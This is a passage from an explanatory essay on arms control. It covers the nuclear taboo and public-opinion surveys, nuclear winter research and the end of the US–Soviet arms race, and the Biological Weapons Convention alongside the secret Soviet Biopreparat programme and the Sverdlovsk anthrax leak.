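A realist can explain much of this without a taboo. In 1990 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney not even to think about nuclear weapons. But Powell's memoir says he ordered a study anyway, and it found that seriously damaging one Iraqi division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons. In Vietnam, American leaders also worried that a nuclear strike would bring in China and perhaps the Soviet Union, so North Vietnam's allies helped deter one.

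Military uselessness does less to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed the ports, bridges and airfields, possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. In Korea, officers who favoured using the bomb found plenty of targets, while those who opposed it found hardly any. Tannenwald takes this as a sign that moral unease influenced military judgement. But officers may equally have opposed using the bomb because they saw no good targets.

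T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, takes a middle position. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul 1995) examined attacks by states without nuclear weapons on states that had them, such as the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. In a 2009 book, Paul described a "tradition" of non-use instead of a taboo. He argued that leaders hold back mainly because using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent, but that they have considered using it too often for it to be unthinkable. "Tradition" fits Eisenhower and Nixon better than Tannenwald's word "taboo", which fits McNamara. The difference matters because a tradition based on reputation should give way once a war is important enough.

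### What people say in surveys

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that American approval of Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 fell from 85% just after the war to 45% by 2015. But according to Stanford News (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino objected that respondents to such polls had never had to choose, as Truman did, between killing enemy civilians and losing many American soldiers.

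In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and they varied the odds of success. When both had a 90% chance, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional chance was only 45%, just over half did. They concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cared mostly about what worked.

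Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a July 2015 survey to try to recreate the choice the United States faced in 1945. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reports that 620 Americans took part. In the survey's scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either march on Tehran or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Respondents read different versions of this scenario.

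| Strike | Alternative | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | Ground war, killing 20,000 American troops | 56% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | The same ground war | 48% |
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | The same ground war | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | A peace that leaves Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure | just over 40% |

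About 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 or 2 million. The first and third rows most clearly measure a specifically nuclear taboo, because the death toll is the same and only the weapon differs. The gap of 11 percentage points shows some aversion, but a taboo ought to produce a far larger one. With so few respondents in each version, part of the gap could also be chance.

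Later studies complicate the earlier findings. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 and found that support fell when the survey prompted people to think about the laws of war. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco reported in 2023 that most Russians disapproved of using nuclear weapons in a war with NATO. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected to invented scenarios altogether and based their experiment on Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

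Schwartz (2024) asked whether people are less tolerant of nuclear use by another country than by their own, as American planners had assumed since 1950. He reports in Lawfare that respondents in the United States and India were no less supportive of a nuclear attack by an ally or partner than of one by their own government. Support for foreign strikes ranged from 37% to 54%, but none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

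### Do voters tell us about leaders?

Tannenwald argues that the taboo restrained presidents through opinion at home, opinion abroad and their own convictions. The surveys mostly concern opinion at home, and they suggest that a president who claimed a nuclear strike would save American soldiers could expect considerable support, at least at first. Schwartz's results also cast some doubt on whether opinion abroad would restrain a president, but Americans and Indians both live in nuclear-armed countries, and the Japanese might answer very differently.

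The surveys do not measure what leaders believe. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) used records of Cold War wargames in which American officials and military officers played out crises, and found the players far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than survey respondents are. Wargames, like surveys, involve no real casualties, but the players had at least thought about what would happen next. Survey respondents are told the death toll and the result in advance, which no president could know.

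The essay *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) calls the survey research theoretically problematic and argues that it makes it harder to understand why states have not used the bomb. This criticism has some merit, because a norm can exist in war plans, training and the habits of officials without showing up in a poll. But if the norm now depends mainly on officials, it is more fragile than Tannenwald's account implies, because a president who does not share it could replace them. In the 1950s, by contrast, the public turned against first use before most policymakers did.

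### From banning use to banning possession

Campaigners have tried to extend the norm against using nuclear weapons to cover having them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition founded in 2007, borrowed its method from the landmine campaign. It asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help them. The Red Cross answered that no country or organisation could provide adequate help. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. These conferences in effect changed the referent object from the state to its inhabitants and neighbours.

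The result was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was adopted in 2017 and came into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another country's, or help anyone else do these things. A nuclear-armed state can join if it takes its weapons off alert at once and destroys them by an agreed deadline. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land in their territory.

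By late 2025 the treaty had 74 full members, about 38% of the world's states. None of them has nuclear weapons, and no NATO country has joined. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would never join, arguing that the treaty is incompatible with deterrence, would not remove a single weapon, and ignores the security problems that make states want such weapons. A government that expects its rivals to keep their nuclear weapons has a reason to stay out, and the treaty gives it no assurance that they will give them up.

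The treaty has therefore passed Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third mark without starting a cascade among the countries that matter most. This does not refute them, since they said only that a cascade rarely starts before that mark and that it needs the critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France were enough for the landmine ban, which spread without the United States. For nuclear weapons, the critical states are the nine that own them. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars cannot predict when or where a norm will reach its tipping point.

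### What the taboo permits

Even if every government obeyed the taboo, much of the danger would remain, because the taboo covers only deliberate first use. Governments can still own nuclear weapons, keep them ready to fire and threaten people with them. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation in 1991, but his secretary of state, James Baker, hinted at it to Saddam Hussein.

The taboo also offers little protection against mistakes. An officer who believes a false alarm thinks the other side has already fired, so he would see his own launch as retaliation, which the norm allows. On submarine B-59, Savitsky prepared to use the nuclear torpedo because he thought a war had begun. Tannenwald adds that the norm may have encouraged the arms race. As nuclear threats became harder to believe, partly for moral reasons, American leaders bought more weapons and made more elaborate plans to make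 the threats credible again.

Constructivists also cannot say how likely the norm is to break. Suppose it has held in six wars in which a nuclear power might have gained by using the bomb. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the norm's strength, puts the chance of a break in the next such war at 1/(6 + 2), or 12.5%. With twenty such wars, the chance would be 1/22, or about 4.5%. These figures are crude, and scholars disagree about which wars to count. Russia's conduct since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 also leaves the norm's strength uncertain. In November 2022 the G20 countries, including Russia, declared that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was inadmissible. Russia has continued to make nuclear threats but has not used the weapons, which is consistent with a taboo, a tradition or a judgement that using them would not help.

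Constructivists can answer that they never promised to predict events. Tannenwald writes that norms "shape realms of possibility" and make some actions more or less likely. Deterrence theorists cannot predict when deterrence will fail either. Constructivists can also say that the limits of today's norm are not permanent. Tannenwald suggested in 1999 that the ban on first use might be only "the tip of the iceberg", and that people might one day regard nuclear deterrence itself as illegitimate. Governments also defended slavery as normal before it came to be seen as illegitimate.

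This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks possessing nuclear weapons can never become shameful, but it is less reassuring about how much time is available. Supporters of votes for women took more than eighty years to reach their tipping point, and they could try again after every defeat. Campaigners against nuclear weapons might not get another chance after a large nuclear war.

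## Nuclear winter and the end of the US–Soviet arms race

In 1983 five American scientists argued that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the planet, so that a nuclear war might starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a class of nuclear missiles, and by the end of 1991 the Cold War was over. Many constructivists treat this as a leading case of rivals changing their interests because their ideas had changed. Many realists reply that the Soviet Union was falling behind and could not afford to keep competing.

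### How burning cities could cool the planet

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across many square kilometres. If they merge into a firestorm, the column of hot air may carry soot into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the clouds. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that no rain falls there to wash the soot out, so it can spread around the world and stay up for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise higher. Less light reaches the ground, so land temperatures and rainfall drop and harvests fail.

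The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars, where an American space probe found in the early 1970s that dust storms warmed the upper air and cooled the surface. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests might do the same on Earth. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan then published the 1983 paper known as TTAPS, after their initials, and Turco coined the term "nuclear winter". In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months.

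Pentagon experts had never considered this effect of smoke. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024) describes an internal study from August 1983 by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The study estimated that about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool land there by 5–10°C on average, and by up to 30°C in places. It assumed that smoke would behave as it does in a normal atmosphere, which it acknowledged was "clearly not valid". Later studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme cooling, but still a catastrophe.

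Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when several of the same scientists began to model smaller wars with better computers. Lili Xia and colleagues went on from climate to food in 2022, combining models of climate, crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show the range:

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
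| **India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons** | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| **India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons** | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| **United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons** | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the world's main crops would yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. The cold would be worst far from the equator. In an India–Pakistan war that put 27 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, the soot alone would reduce calories from crops and fish by between 30% and 86% in the United States, Russia, China and other northern nuclear powers, but by less than 10% in India and Pakistan.

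These famine figures depend on politics as well as physics. Xia and colleagues assumed that every country would stop exporting food. They also calculated that if countries shared food equally, gave people all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Many of the 2.5 billion deaths would therefore come from governments looking after their own people first, as a realist would expect.

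### How much soot would rise?

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, challenged the smallest of these scenarios in 2018. They simulated the fires in detail and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the simulation used a thinly built suburb of Atlanta and covered only 40 minutes of burning, which left too little fuel and time for a firestorm. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further. This supports Robock and Toon's account of how soot rises, but those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest scenario in the table.

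Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgement. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is not evidence about how much of a modern city would burn. Livermore's own 1983 study was also an exception to this pattern.

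The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not endorse either side. It found that the fires and the human response were among the least certain steps between the explosions and a famine, and called for different teams to run their models on the same scenarios. It also thought that earlier studies had often assumed too many weapons, and proposed assuming 2,000 warheads for a large war.

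The United Nations has appointed a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, its first such study since 1988. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the report is due in 2027. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) said that the collapse of supply chains could spread the damage even to places where crops survived.

Despite the uncertainty, the expected death toll from famine is large. If the largest scenario in the table has only a 10% chance of being right, and there would be no famine otherwise, the expected number of deaths from hunger in such a war is still about 530 million, more than the explosions would cause.

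### A danger that returns to the attacker

Carl Sagan saw at once that even if a country destroyed all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, it might still starve because of smoke from the enemy's burning cities. Robock and Toon later called this "self-assured destruction". Suppose an American president in 1983 believed there was a 10% chance that a first strike would starve half of the 234 million Americans, even if it prevented any Soviet retaliation. The expected American death toll would then be about 12 million.

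A purely selfish state should worry about nuclear winter. Deterrence theorists had mostly counted the harm a state would suffer from its enemy's weapons, and nuclear winter added harm from the state's own weapons. That narrowed the gap between a state's losses and humanity's. This complicates the constructivists' case, because a leader could fear nuclear winter without caring about humanity.

But governments did not draw the same conclusion from the science. President Reagan took the theory seriously. In February 1985 he recalled the famines that followed the eruption of Tambora in 1815 and asked, "if one volcano can do that, what are we talking about" with a nuclear war. The Defense Department officially stressed the technical doubts and held that existing nuclear policy was still right.

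Soviet officials said publicly that nuclear winter was certain, while Soviet scientists privately admitted large doubts. In *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), the CIA concluded that the Soviet research was derived almost entirely from American models and was useful mainly as propaganda. It did not expect nuclear winter alone to change Soviet nuclear policy, partly because Soviet leaders saw no sign that Washington was changing its own plans, but it said it did not know what those leaders privately believed. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader three months after the CIA finished the assessment.

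### Common security and new thinking

An international commission under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, had already proposed an alternative to the arms race in its 1982 report, *Common Security*. The report argued that in the nuclear age neither side could make itself safe by making the other less safe, so the two had to seek security together. This directly addresses the security dilemma by holding that a government should prefer steps that do not frighten its rival. For example, the commission proposed removing short-range nuclear weapons from a strip of central Europe on both sides of the East–West border.

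Its members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States. Soviet physicists also met Western campaigners for a nuclear "freeze", and an international doctors' movement with American and Soviet leaders won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Some Soviet analysts were writing about "new thinking" by 1982–83.

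Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev had spent his career as a party official in a farming region and knew little about nuclear weapons before his last few years in the Politburo, the ruling committee. During a simulated attack, he refused to order retaliation, saying he would not press the button "even for training purposes". After his first meeting with Reagan, he brought Arbatov and the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeyev into his circle of advisers. His version of new thinking held that security was indivisible and that common human interests came before class struggle, the latter being close to heresy for a communist leader.

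Not everything Gorbachev did in this period was new. He and Reagan agreed at Geneva in November 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war. Zubok reports that the Politburo had agreed on this point since the 1970s, though Reagan's adviser took the Geneva statement for a major Soviet reversal. Two senior officials who defended strict nuclear parity, Sergei Akhromeyev and Georgy Kornienko, devised Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000.

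The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 seems to have affected Gorbachev more deeply. Soviet troops had to evacuate whole districts because of a single reactor. Soon afterwards he told Richard Nixon that there was no point in one side arming without limit, because the weaker side could detonate its bombs on its own soil and slowly kill them both.

Gorbachev and Reagan met again at Reykjavik in October 1986. They agreed on more disarmament in two days than all their predecessors combined, and Reagan suggested eliminating nuclear weapons by 1996. Gorbachev accepted on condition that the United States gave up space tests of components of its planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan refused and the meeting collapsed. Zubok thinks it would have succeeded if Gorbachev had asked only for a deal on medium-range missiles.

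The two countries signed that deal, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev even gave up the Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 450 kilometres, which was below the treaty's minimum.

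### Ideas, money or politics?

In his 1992 article, Alexander Wendt used Gorbachev as an example of how a state can escape a hostile relationship. Its leaders first question the belief that conflict is inevitable. They then treat the rival as a possible partner and make concessions that undermine its image of them as an enemy, though this works only if the rival responds. Robert English, in *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), traced the new ideas to Soviet intellectuals who had been reading and meeting Westerners since the 1950s. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits networks of scientists. It argues that they had trouble reaching anyone in power in a dictatorship, but could achieve a lot once they did, because one sympathetic leader could turn their advice into policy. Evangelista thinks they helped persuade Gorbachev to stop nuclear testing in 1985 and to extend the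 pause until February 1987, although the United States kept testing.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the main realist reply in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing for years, the military took a far larger share of the economy than in the United States, and the country was cut off from the international production that was making Western firms more inventive. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that ideas changed largely because the old policy had become too expensive. Gorbachev similarly warned before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". A speaker in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Gorbachev cut the military. Putin has done the exact opposite* (2022) adds that Gorbachev rose to power with the help of hardliners in the security services, who feared falling further behind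 the West.

Liberals look to politics inside each country. Gorbachev told PBS in 2001 that reform came because an educated people had outgrown the system. But Soviet citizens had few ways to press their government for reform, and Gorbachev could ignore or dismiss opponents of disarmament as no American president could. A liberal who follows Moravcsik would say that a different group now controlled the state and wanted resources for civilian industry. Domestic politics is easier to see on the American side, where Secretary of State George Shultz told Gorbachev that he needed an agreement that looked equal so that he could defend it before the Senate. Institutions also helped. Soviet negotiators accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces at talks in Stockholm in 1986, which made it easier to arrange inspections under the INF Treaty. Such institutions made the deal workable, but they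 had existed in some form through years of deadlock.

All these explanations predict a more cautious Soviet Union, so we can only test them against each other on details where they differ, such as timing. If economic trouble produced the new ideas, the ideas should have appeared after it. English's evidence that they began decades earlier counts against the economic explanation, although they had little influence on policy until growth had slowed. Zubok dates serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the treaty, but leaders can act on trouble they see coming.

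A better test is whether officials with different beliefs reacted to economic decline in the same way. At first they mostly did. Even Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister who had opposed Baruch's plan in 1946, supported arms reductions, which supports Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. Officials stopped agreeing when Gorbachev began to give up more than he got. Officers muttered about treason, and Gorbachev eased Kornienko out of his post. When a young German landed a light aircraft in Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to purge the military leadership. Economic decline explains why nearly everyone wanted a deal, but not why Gorbachev accepted such an unequal one.

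Gorbachev's choice of cuts also suggests that he was not only trying to save money. A government short of money should start with its largest expenses, which for the Soviet Union were tanks and troops. Under the INF Treaty, he instead gave up missiles that the country had already paid for, and after Reykjavik he assured his colleagues that the defence budget was safe. He announced large troop cuts only in December 1988. A realist can plausibly answer that he had to calm relations with the West before he could safely send soldiers home, but to attempt this through one-sided concessions, he must already have believed that the West would not exploit them. On balance, Soviet decline probably made some retreat likely, while ideas determined how far and how peacefully it went.

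### How much did nuclear winter matter?

Gorbachev himself gave nuclear winter some of the credit for ending the arms race. Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000) quotes him saying that American and Russian models of nuclear winter were "a great stimulus to us". In 1994 he recalled that he already knew the report on nuclear winter when he took charge of the Soviet arsenal. His remark to Nixon also resembles Sagan's argument about self-assured destruction.

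These are weak grounds for a large claim. Gorbachev ran an environmental organisation by 2000 and had a reason to stress environmental motives. His remark to Nixon came just after Chernobyl and fits radioactive fallout as well as it fits cold. In 1994 he also said that a thousandth of the world's nuclear weapons could destroy all life. That belief goes far beyond anything in TTAPS and would have made nuclear war unthinkable even without that paper. Zubok's account of the decisions themselves repeatedly mentions the American missile defence, the missiles in West Germany, Chernobyl and the Soviet economy, but hardly mentions nuclear winter. Gromyko reportedly received a briefing on nuclear winter and continued to defend parity.

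Research on nuclear winter most likely strengthened a conviction Gorbachev already held and gave him a scientific argument for it. A Politburo record of someone changing his position on a particular weapon because of the research would be clear evidence that it did more, but historians have not produced one.

### Why the change came in 1985

The end of the arms race is good evidence that a shared danger can change how rivals define their interests. Gorbachev came to regard American insecurity as a problem for his own country, which is hard to explain with a theory that treats interests as fixed. But by the mid-1980s, when this change came, each superpower had been able to destroy the other for about twenty years, and *Common Security* had been in print for three. Constructivists did not foresee the timing, and Wendt explained the change only afterwards. Realists did no better, since most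 expected the contest to continue.

Much depended on who happened to be in office. Gorbachev became leader because his elderly predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, died after thirteen months in power, and the American president at the time, Reagan, also disliked nuclear weapons. Margaret Thatcher faced the same danger but dismissed a nuclear-free world as a romantic fantasy. Another Soviet leader might have responded to the same decline by negotiating more slowly and insisting on equal cuts.

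The new definition of interests did not last long after these leaders left office. By the end of the 1990s Russia's military doctrine allowed it to respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and in 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it. When the United Nations voted in 2024 to study the effects of nuclear war, China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour, while Russia, Britain and France voted against and the United States abstained.

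## The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

While Mikhail Gorbachev was giving up nuclear missiles, his government was running an enormous biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had promised not to have one when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, along with the United States, Britain and many other countries. The convention, which banned germ and toxin weapons, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it from the day it came into force.

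### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing biological weapons and keep only defensive research. It destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Realists can explain this by saying that states give up weapons they don't need. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

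But these weapons were not useless. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown they could kill on a huge scale. It suggests that defence planners feared poor countries would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to mislead others into thinking they were hardly worth having. This is a better realist argument, since a nuclear power gains if nobody else can get a cheap substitute. But it applies equally to the Soviet Union, which did the opposite at almost the same time.

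Nixon was also facing protests over the use of tear gas and the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* connects his announcement with this pressure, and adds that he let the army go on using tear gas. His troops were not using the biological weapons he gave up.

Constructivists put more weight on disgust at using disease as a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned germ warfare, and the preamble to the 1972 convention calls it "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Soviet propaganda is good evidence that the disgust was real. From 1949 Moscow falsely accused the United States of using germ weapons, most famously in Korea, which would have been pointless if nobody minded. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a Soviet marshal who boasted in 1938 that his country was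 "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an aggressor, which the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought a gross indiscretion. Yet they kept the weapons, and so did the United States until 1969. The norm seems to have influenced leaders' public statements much more than their actions.

### A treaty without inspectors

Until then diplomats had discussed biological and chemical weapons together. Britain, which had ended its own programme, proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final wording. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. American officials thought Moscow would never accept inspectors anyway, according to Cross (2021).

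The convention came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological agents for purposes or in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

A liberal can say that the treaty served both sides. The United States got other countries to promise what it had already done, the Soviet Union got an American promise in writing, and both made it harder for weaker states to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But the treaty gave neither side the information about cheating that Keohane expected institutions to provide. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a government that expects to cheat unnoticed for fourteen years benefits from honesty only if it values next year at least 95% as much as this one.

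### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of it. Scientists were to use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs more useful in war. Part of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest biological weapons programme that any country has undertaken.

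Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health had 40 to 50 sites between them. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if leaders expected a major war.

The purpose of the weapons is less clear. The newspaper describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with epidemics that would kill the survivors. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles, and says Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the United States beyond Alaska. He concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. His view fits the equipment better, but the Soviet war plans are still secret.

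### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent, and anthrax spores escaped over the southern part of the city. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the truth came out. That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany briefly reported a germ accident. American analysts re-examined satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around the compound.

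This was not enough to prove a violation, even inside the US government. In the *Intelligence Assessment* published by the Office of the Historian, an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the plant still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident pointed to weapons stocks, but did not think there was adequate evidence of current production.

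Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, doubted that there had been a leak. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government had damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later investigations did not support. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence favoured the Soviet story about meat.

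That October the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. His successor in the Kremlin, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted to President Bush in February 1992 that the programme existed.

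Meselson then took a team to the city and changed his mind. His team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Establishing the cause of this single accident had taken fifteen years. Even then, Meselson thought the leak might have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the convention allows, but American weapons specialists thought this ridiculous.

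Gorbachev's denials are awkward for constructivists who credit his new thinking with ending the nuclear arms race. The documents that Hoffman (2010) published show Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up. Leitenberg partly excuses Gorbachev because his officers lied to him and his country was falling apart. Gorbachev probably also denied the germ programme because admitting to it meant confessing to a crime and getting nothing in return, whereas he could publicly trade Soviet nuclear missiles for American ones.

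### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet leaders apparently believed that the United States was cheating too, and American agents had encouraged them to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent continued to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

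The effect of the deception is uncertain. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But two years later Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both statements can be true if the deception influenced the work Moscow did but not its decision to violate the convention.

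The episode resembles a security dilemma in which one side had already disarmed. The United States had no good way to prove that it had ended its weapons programme, and its own agents were saying that it hadn't. Inspectors would have protected the Soviet Union from wrongly believing that the American programme continued, and the United States from Soviet cheating.

Zilinskas explains the programme mainly by conditions inside the Soviet system, though he also mentions the foreign dangers its leaders perceived. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind the West, and scientists who wanted to introduce genetic engineering decided to "play the military card" by promising new weapons. The military's system for acquiring weapons also favoured the project. This is the kind of explanation Moravcsik would look for, and it explains why two nuclear powers in similar positions made opposite choices. The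 evidence is thin, though. The official papers on the decision are still classified, and most of the people who have talked worked for Biopreparat and were not senior enough to know what the top leaders thought.

### Why germs are harder to check than missiles

A biological weapons laboratory is harder to detect than a missile silo, which satellites can count, because it can fit inside an ordinary building and much of its equipment has civilian uses. Biology also has no equivalent of a uranium mine to watch, so these weapons can't be controlled through their raw material, as Barnard and colleagues hoped in 1946 to control the bomb. Stocks are also easy to hide because germs multiply. A government can keep small samples and some idle factories, as the Soviet Union did, and make the weapons only when it expects a war.

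Civilian uses also produce false alarms. Suppose that 5 of a country's 1,000 biological laboratories are doing illegal work, and that inspectors identify 90% of these but also wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent ones. They will accuse about 54 laboratories, about 50 of them wrongly. A guilty government can then point to the wrongly accused laboratories and dismiss the inspections altogether.

Inspection can still be useful, because a programme with 40 or more sites would have been hard to hide from people who could visit any of them. In the 1990s Western governments paid to convert former Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and their visits satisfied them that the work there was now legitimate. Russia also promised in September 1992 to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do this failed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Much is still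 unknown about what happened to the programme's germ cultures and its thousands of staff, a question raised in the 1999 article *Nuclear blindness*.

### The talks in 2026

Members of the convention tried in the 1990s to add an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. They put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, officials had marked 93.5% of its draft report in green (meaning agreed) or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

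The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that artificial intelligence and other advances were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. He urged them to agree that week on recommendations for the next review conference, in 2027.

The proposals include one body to follow new science and another to promote cooperation. On verification, the draft mostly lists subjects for further discussion, so even a successful session would not establish inspections. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) notes that the convention still provides no way to check compliance, 51 years after it came into force.

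### Mirror life

Some biologists have acted faster than governments. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) defines mirror life as a hypothetical organism built from the opposite forms.

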